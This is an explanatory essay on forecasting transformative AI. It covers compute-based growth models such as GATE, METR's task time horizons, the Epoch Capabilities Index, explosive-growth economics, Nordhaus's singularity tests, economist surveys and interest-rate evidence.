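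So the planner invests early and heavily. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was $500 billion. In the model, much of the early money comes out of investment in ordinary capital, and growth follows later. Growth can pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and it passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, once AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

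### A growth forecast without growth data

These models forecast world output, but almost all their evidence is about inputs such as compute. Economic data set the starting values and some of the parameters, and the models then calculate growth from compute, the mapping from compute to tasks, and the production function. A better estimate of the compute needed for full automation would therefore change the forecast a great deal, whereas a disappointing year for productivity would hardly affect it.

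These models therefore produce conditional forecasts, and Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that the model's outputs are not Epoch's own predictions. GATE's default settings gave 23% world growth in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, Potlogea and Ho agreed that this was extremely unlikely to come true. They treat the results as qualitative and care most about how easily growth accelerates in the model.

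Davidson was more cautious about inferring economic output from AI capability. His milestones describe what AI could readily do, and he expected deployment across the economy to take about a decade. Physical capital also limits GDP in his model. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, even infinite cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if capital and technology were held fixed. For these reasons he preferred capability measures and called economic ones lagging indicators.

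In GATE, investment is one economic indicator that should move early. If investors had the planner's knowledge, they would be spending a large share of world output on chips well before AI produced much. They were not doing so in 2025, which could mean that they were missing an opportunity or that the model is wrong.

### Is the planner a fair stand-in for investors?

Potlogea and Ho take the difference as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they say they can't fully explain it. They tried making research less rewarding, to reflect the benefits that leak to competitors. They also tried having the planner face a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, these corrections lower the first year's investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above anything observed.

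This is a weak test of investors' doubts, because a planner who sees an even chance of full automation is still very optimistic. Real investors may also fear regulation, taxes or competitors who take the profits. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, points out that a planner's choices would match those of an ideal market apart from the side effects of research. But those side effects could lead companies to invest either more or less than the planner would. Companies racing for a monopoly may spend too much, and they ignore the risks that AI creates for everyone else. It seems more likely that the planner's foresight is unrealistic than that investors overlooked $25 trillion of worthwhile projects.

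Even so, GATE improves on a fixed spending path. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research severely criticises the model, but in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* he says it is better than earlier models at showing how AI earnings pay for new chip factories.

### The guess in the middle

Both models depend on a gap that nobody has measured. Davidson described his evidence as weak, and the *GATE* paper says the same of its own. GATE's default is also partly circular, because the model appears to use compute to derive when automation will begin, but the default compute threshold already reflects a belief about that date. Epoch AI started from studies that expected substantial automation within about a decade, estimated that compute would grow by five orders of magnitude in that time, and set the start of automation at the resulting 10^30.5 FLOP.

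The usual reply is to try many values, as Davidson did. This shows how uncertain the answer is and explains why his 80% range runs from under a year to more than twelve years. But trying many values can't correct an error in the form of the mapping. Both models rank all tasks on a single scale of difficulty and assume that compute moves AI steadily along it. Neither treats data as a separate input, though data may be what a system lacks when a task depends on physical experience or on records that nobody has kept.

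### Greenblatt's objection: no superhuman AI

Greenblatt's main objection to GATE is that its "fatal assumptions" amount to ignoring AI that works much faster or better than people. He had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it, but the equations largely support his objection. Research progress in GATE depends on spending, and a dollar buys no more research when AI becomes a better researcher. Doubling the research budget makes software improve only about 10% faster. Once AI can do every human task, further training has no value in the model, so training compute falls to zero. Greenblatt found even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median.

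Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE excludes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself rapidly without much more hardware or economic growth. They also note that it leaves out AI's effects on other technology. They take some comfort that sceptics criticise the model from the opposite direction, for leaving out robotics and slow adoption. But the sizes of these omissions are unknown, so they may not cancel out. GATE is better suited to the years before full automation than to those after it, and forecasters who expect AI research to speed itself up need a different model.

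### Tasks that stay human

Many economists expect the tasks that AI cannot do to limit growth through the Baumol effect, in which the economy is increasingly constrained by the activities that do not become cheap as others do. Both models include this effect through a negative ρ, and Potlogea and Ho were surprised at how little it slowed growth. They combined the two corrections above with a third, under which workers displaced by AI never move to other tasks. GATE still produced 12% growth with 40% of tasks automated, about the peak rate of the East Asian economic miracles, and explosive growth near full automation.

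The production function shows why. Suppose humans always do 10% of tasks, AI labour for the rest is unlimited, and displaced workers move into the human tasks. With GATE's default ρ, output could still rise about 45-fold without any new capital. At ρ = −5, the most severe setting GATE allows, it could rise about sixfold. Such bottlenecks limit output, but the economy may grow very fast before it reaches that limit.

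How reassuring this is depends on whether ρ describes the real economy. Epoch AI took its default value of ρ from historical estimates for whole economies, none of which had artificial workers. Golub objects that the model keeps ρ fixed, although the way people and AI depend on each other will change as AI improves. He suspects that many of the model's qualitative results might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy. He also notes that automation may create new human tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs developed by AI, and asks for a fuller discussion of what the model misses by ignoring them.

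GATE also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. In the version with doubtful investors, only the planner's beliefs differ, and full automation still arrives. It further assumes that software can replace manual workers without the cost of robots, which Epoch AI acknowledges is unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho's result therefore weakens the claim that partial automation cannot speed up growth much, but it provides no evidence that AI will ever be able to do the remaining tasks.

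## The capability case: extrapolating task length and benchmark indices

Cotra, Davidson and the GATE team had to guess how much compute it takes to automate human work. Forecasters who extrapolate capabilities can skip that guess. They give successive AI systems the same kinds of task, plot the results against time and extend the trend.

This approach also captures every source of progress at once, including training compute, algorithms, data, test-time compute and the software around a model. A forecaster can see that scores rose without knowing which of these was responsible. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in 2. Trying something else after a failure makes an AI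 system much more useful, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this improvement from a FLOP count.

The weakness of this approach is that a trend alone gives no reason to expect it to continue. Forecasters who use compute can check whether anyone is building the chip factories and data centres their forecast needs, but those who extrapolate capability scores have to assume that whatever raised the scores will keep doing so at the same rate.

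### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known capability trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests how much AI agents can do by themselves. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time.

The first step is to collect tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing financial trades so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours.

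METR then timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt can't dominate. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timing. The professionals were new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or contractor could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

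Next, the agent attempts each task repeatedly, about eight times in the original study and six now. METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For each agent, the fit estimates β, which describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h, the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

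On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon should succeed on about 65% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 35% at four-hour tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which requires halving the task length about 2.3 times (ln 4 / 0.6), to about 24 minutes. That is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter.

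An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

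### How fast the horizon doubles

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models over this period doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate changes the length of the horizon but barely affects how fast it grows.

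"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" expresses more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any particular model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is overestimated by about the same factor, which raises the trend line without making it steeper. Even a tenfold error in the horizons equals 3.3 doublings, or less than two years at the long-run rate.

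In January 2026 METR revised its measurements. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228, and it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the recent one became shorter:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
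| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The other rows changed because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The trend therefore depends on the tasks as well as the models, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the tasks.

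The revision also raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR has human timings for only five of these and estimated the rest, so the task lengths are least certain in the range where an extrapolation has to start.

### Other kinds of work

A trend in software tasks may be weak evidence about other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method to existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, competitive programming and computer use, and looked separately at Tesla's self-driving software.

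The method had to be rougher because many benchmarks publish only an overall score. METR assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Human times were also often hard to get. For one set of maths problems, Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, built an app to time his own attempts.

Scientific questions, maths contests and programming were similar to METR's own tasks, with horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more that doubled every two to six months. Tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen or browser had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but these grew at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, computer use was about two years behind. Self-driving improved far more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

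A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and in some domains they aren't. Models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, presumably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning.

The study makes it less likely that software is an outlier, but it leaves out much of the economy. Almost all of its evidence comes from benchmarks, which are easy to run and score and therefore easy for developers to train on. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. It also argues that the date of full automation probably depends on whichever skills AI acquires last, and studying the skills AI is relatively good at doesn't measure how quickly those are improving.

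### From five hours to a month

Extrapolating the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

days to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon)

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) in METR's January revision. Kwa and colleagues took one month of full-time work, 167 hours, as their target. That is about 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings.

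At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, five doublings take 980 days and reach the one-month horizon around August 2028. At the rate since 2023, one every 131 days, they take 655 days and end in September 2027. The rate since 2024 would bring the date forward to February 2027. Kwa and colleagues originally expected the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so the newer data put it near the early end of that range or before it.

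The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, about one doubling in either direction, which moves the date by roughly four to eight months. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. These errors matter less than the choice of growth rate, but METR's tasks can no longer be used to decide between the rates. The slower rate implies a horizon of about 20 hours by December 2026 and the faster one about 39, and METR has warned since May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

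There is also no particular reason to think that the world changes when the horizon reaches a month. Other targets give very different dates:

| Target | Doublings needed | At 196 days each | At 131 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-week (40 hours) | 2.9 | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.0 | August 2028 | September 2027 |
| One work-month, at 80% success | 7.3 | October 2029 | July 2028 |
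| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | June 2030 | December 2028 |
| Ten work-years | 11.9 | April 2032 | February 2030 |

The third row assumes the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon. For a one-month target, the two growth rates give dates 11 months apart. Moving the target from a week to ten years delays the date by more than three years at the faster rate and almost five at the slower one.

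The right target depends on how far people can divide up the work that matters. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them. If most valuable work is like that, AI with a horizon of a day or a week could take over much of it. Research may be different, since each result changes what is worth trying next, and a project that nobody can split might require a horizon of months or years. Cotra faced a similar question when she chose an effective horizon length for training. Capability forecasters still have to guess how capable transformative AI must be, even though they avoid estimating the compute it needs.

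The forecast also depends on how transformation is defined. AI that can do a month-long programming task might be enough for someone who expects automated AI research to bring about the rest of the transformation. Karnofsky's jobs test covers most of the world's full-time work, including skills at which AI may be improving far more slowly. At the pace METR found for self-driving, five doublings of task length would take more than eight years.

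### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of ability to show a long trend, since weak models all score about zero on hard benchmarks and strong models all score near the maximum on easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is similar to the way examiners compare students who took different exams.

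The method assumes that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark a single difficulty D, and that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly as capability increases.

Models that have taken more than one benchmark allow the benchmarks to be placed on a common scale. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a medium one, while model B scores 80% on the medium test and 20% on a hard one. If every slope is 1, A is 2.2 units above the easy test and 0.8 below the medium one, while B is 1.4 units above the medium test and 1.4 below the hard one. So B is 2.2 units more capable than A, and the hard test is 5.8 units harder than the easy one, although no model took both.

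Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The data determine only relative positions, so someone has to choose the scale's starting point and unit size. For the published index, Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at 126.

Although the calculation uses no information about compute or release dates, the capability of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To check the trend, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the data up to September 2024, just before a new type of model appeared. That line would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

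An index score doesn't measure an amount of work, so a forecaster cannot say which score would count as transformative. Ho and colleagues therefore converted their scores into METR's time horizons, since the two correlated well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). They extended the trend to October 2028 and projected a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, since the paper's formula converts the projected score into about 1,900 hours, nearly a full work-year. METR's faster trend reaches a work-year only two months later. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ho and colleagues based the conversion on METR's data.

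A single number also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Someone who cares mainly about automated AI research might reasonably prefer the software score.

### The acceleration in 2024

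Progress on the index appears to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI put the gain at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It later compared types of model instead of periods, using data up to September 2026. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had improved by 14 points a year since they first appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without this ability. At 14 points a year, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took 29 months, would take about 20 months.

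The first statistical evidence for the change was fairly weak. Ho and colleagues found that the rate had risen 1.95-fold in April 2024, just below the twofold increase they counted as an acceleration. In tests on simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases without one. The method is useful as an early warning of a possible change, and Ho and colleagues recommend it only in combination with other evidence.

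Better evidence came in April 2026, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. The index, METR's time horizon and a combined maths score all showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these three measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

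The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, allows no outside tools, and has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. The three measures also overlap in the models they cover and the skills they test, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

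In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. The old method found the single set of capabilities and difficulties that best fitted the scores. The new Bayesian method, presented in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

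Perfect scores remain hard to handle because the S-shaped curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) reports that the new index is sensitive to how Epoch AI clips these scores.

No model released between mid-June and the end of August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162 on the index, and the frontier fell about three points below its trend. GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November. Epoch AI had projected about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the new record was at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to its own development could be speeding up progress, but they caution that this is one data point. Even at an unchanged pace, about one new record in twenty should land above the 90% interval.

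## The economic case: growth, capital shares and interest rates

Economic output offers a clearer threshold for transformative AI than a time horizon or an index score, because a second Industrial Revolution would itself be an economic event. Neither of the other measures has an obvious level at which the world changes. A definition of transformative AI as AI that raises world growth to 30% a year doesn't need to specify which skills, or how many FLOP, that would take.

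Economic output has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a test does. It also reflects every obstacle between a capable model and a change in people's lives. Models' scores on a coding benchmark can keep rising however long it takes to build a power plant or finish a drug trial. If those delays hold back the economy, growth will stay low, so an economist who watches growth doesn't need to know in advance which obstacle will matter.

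### When capital can do the work

At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in 2.6 years. Over 25 years, the first economy roughly doubles and the second grows about 700-fold. No economy has ever sustained 30% growth for that long, so the case for it comes from theory.

A company can use its profits to build a second factory, but it can't make more people to run it. In standard models this limits growth, because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. If AI could replace workers, companies could buy it as they buy machines, and the workforce could grow as fast as investment allowed.

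Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out what happens next. If machines can do all the work, output is

Y = A × K^β

where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and A is technology. If β is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Investment also pays for research, which raises A, although new ideas get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if

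λ/φ + β > 1

where λ/φ measures how much technology gains from extra research. An estimate for the American economy puts it at about 0.32, so doubling research eventually improves technology by about 25%. The condition then holds for any β above 0.68. At exactly 0.68, doubling the machines raises output by 60%, and the better technology brings the total to double. Above that level, doubling investment more than doubles output, which pays for even more investment.

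Their second argument doesn't need better technology at all. With A constant, growth still exceeds 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that the economy invests. At 20%, which is within the historical range for Western countries, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the actual cost by assuming that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, and pricing that computation on 2023 hardware. Their estimate was also $15,000.

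That is a narrow pass, and it depends on the same estimate of the brain's computing power that Cotra used. With her tenfold allowance for less efficient engineering, an AI worker would have cost $150,000, and the economy would have had to invest its entire output to reach 30% growth. But if hardware prices halve every two and a half years, as she assumed, they would offset that tenfold difference in a little over eight years.

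A third argument is that automating a large share of tasks within a few years would cause a surge in output even if growth later slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in this estimate because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

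### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that this process had started. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), which appeared in its final form in 2021, he defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year. Whether computers can cause one depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use information capital (computers and software) in place of labour and other inputs. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs eventually limit output and further progress in computing hardly matters. If it is above 1, capital earns a growing share of income, and growth rises with that share:

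output growth = share × (growth in capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − share) × growth in labour

If the amount of capital grows by 5% a year, its quality improves by 10% a year and labour is constant, output grows by 4.5% a year with a capital share of 0.3 and by 13.5% with a share of 0.9. The extra output then pays for more capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Wages eventually rise extraordinarily fast too, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

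He derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data that ended around 2015:

| What should happen | Why | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise a shortage of workers limits output | Ambiguous; estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | Output accelerates while labour does not | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines replace workers | Weakly positive |
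| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Information capital improves and accumulates quickly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Investors favour the kind that improves fastest | Weakly positive |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | Gains that official statistics miss in computers should appear in the industries that use them | Negative |

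Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when that share passes 80%, which would happen around 2100 at the existing pace. The date deserves little weight because he assumed a constant pace for a process that should accelerate if the theory is right. The calculation still shows how far the American economy was from the conditions in the model.

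The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left the capital-output test out of its tracker because the ratio might move in either direction. It could rise at first, if computers accumulate before they automate much, and fall later as each machine produces far more. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against a coming acceleration. The lab also dropped the tests of elasticity and unmeasured gains, which are hard to estimate regularly, and kept the other three.

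One of its additions is a measure of how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up with the owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100% in some industry, machines would be making more machines without any human labour. This is the feedback loop in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, and it could close in electronics while most of the economy still looked normal.

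### Slow sectors and other bottlenecks

Fast progress in one part of the economy can have little effect on total growth. Nordhaus illustrates this "Baumol effect" with an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. If productivity grows by 30% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts, and people spend half their money on each, total consumption grows by about 15.5% a year. But information keeps getting cheaper, and if people don't want much more of it, they spend a growing share of their income on handicrafts. Once information makes up only a tenth of spending, total consumption grows by 3.9% a year, even though productivity in information is still growing by 30%.

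American spending fits this pattern only weakly. Nordhaus compared 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year because the shares of fast and slow industries had barely changed. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if AI made the gap between those industries much wider. Information technology was an exception, taking a growing share of spending as its prices fell.

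Many of the slow sectors are slow because they need people, and AI might change that. Nordhaus points out that going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot altogether. The Baumol effect is therefore a good reason to expect modest growth if AI can do most jobs, but a much weaker one if it can do them all.

Even then, other things could be scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods and services from humans. They criticize many of these for not being quantified. This is fair, because the level at which a shortage would stop growth matters a great deal. If the limit were ten times present output, the economy could still grow at 30% a year for almost nine years. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously,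 but think it would generally need lasting cooperation between countries that each had a strong incentive to go ahead.

### What economists forecast

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 percentage points. A RAND growth model gives 3.8 points if the economy adopts AI agents. People who work in AI tend to give higher forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

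These forecasters disagree about both how good AI will get and what it will do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated these questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030 and then forecast the American economy under each one.

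In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. It does this work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. They gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI can complete almost any five-day freelance coding job.

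The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year overall, somewhat above the 2% or so in most official forecasts, and only 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Across all the survey's expert groups, the forecast for that scenario was about 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic partners, notes that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. The economists' 80% interval for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario was wide, at 1% to 7%, but even 7% is far below explosive growth.

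The economists answered before most of the models that now lead the Epoch index existed, so some might give the rapid scenario a higher chance today. But even an economist who moved from the median forecast to certainty about rapid progress would add only one percentage point to their growth forecast. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about the effects of very capable AI, and less from beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

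Growth of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with machines that can do nearly any job for what a human worker costs. Several economists explained that new technologies spread slowly, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The first two are good reasons to expect a delay after 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050. The third is based on economies that all needed human workers, so it is weak evidence about one that doesn't. Still, the growth models have never been tested on such an economy either, and some of the economists' doubts concern things the models leave out, such as war or social unrest.

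### Interest rates as a forecast

Growth statistics can't register an acceleration before it happens, but prices in financial markets might. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. Their argument starts from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ is how strongly people want to even out their consumption over time.

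If θ = 1, the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their consumption. Someone who consumes $100 this year and expects to consume $130 next year would then value an extra dollar next year at 1/1.3 of a dollar today. They would lend money only for a return of about 30%, plus a little for impatience (ρ). If ρ is 1%, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 1 + 2 = 3%, and growth of 30% gives 1 + 30 = 31%.

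The prospect of catastrophe also raises interest rates. A person who thinks there is an even chance that everyone will be dead next year has little reason to save, and would want $20 back for every $10 lent. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect either great wealth or extinction. Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while faster expected growth raises both expected profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, which push share prices in opposite directions.

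Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also calculated rates for different probabilities. They assumed that it would bring 30% growth with an 85% chance and extinction with a 15% chance:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 dates) | about 3 points |
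| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Their model predicted a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and 5.9% with Cotra's forecast dates for its arrival. They concluded that market prices were strongly inconsistent with transformative AI within ten years and didn't imply that it was especially likely within 30 to 50.

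Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested whether real rates follow expected growth. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a point on average. This supports the direction of the rule but suggests that θ is nearer 0.5 than 1, which would put the real rate under 30% growth at about 17%. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues argue that a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh all other influences on rates. That is plausible for the last two rows of the table, but a rise of half a point or one point could easily have another cause.

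### Are investors paying attention?

The obvious objection is that few bond traders can have thought carefully about explosive growth at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was a month old. Chow and colleagues answer that a mistake this large would let other investors make a lot of money. If real rates had to rise by three percentage points, American government bonds would lose about 12% of their value, or $2 trillion, and anyone who had bet against them would profit. But such a bet might take many years to pay off and could lose money in the meantime. It would also pay nothing if transformative AI led to sudden human extinction.

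Investor inattention is now a less convincing explanation for low real rates. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years, so investors clearly take AI seriously. Yet The Asia Business Daily, using Bloomberg data, reported that the market's real rate for the five years starting in 2031 was only about 2% in May 2026. If the Ramsey rule is right, investors who expected 30% growth in the early 2030s would be very unlikely to lend at that rate.

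The rule may be wrong for this case, however. It treats everyone as one average person with a known future. If growth is uncertain, people save more as a precaution, and the rule becomes

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²V

where V is the variance of growth. Suppose investors expect 5% growth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that V is 0.04. With θ = 2, growth adds 10 points to the rate and uncertainty takes away 8. Growth that consists of entirely new goods might also fail to raise rates, because people who expect wonderful things to buy later have a reason to keep saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

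Inequality could make interest rates fall even as growth rises. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds expect to become poorer. Chow and colleagues argued earlier that the newly rich would dominate the market and push rates up. Nobody has data from an economy like Maresca's to show which group would set the price of safe bonds.

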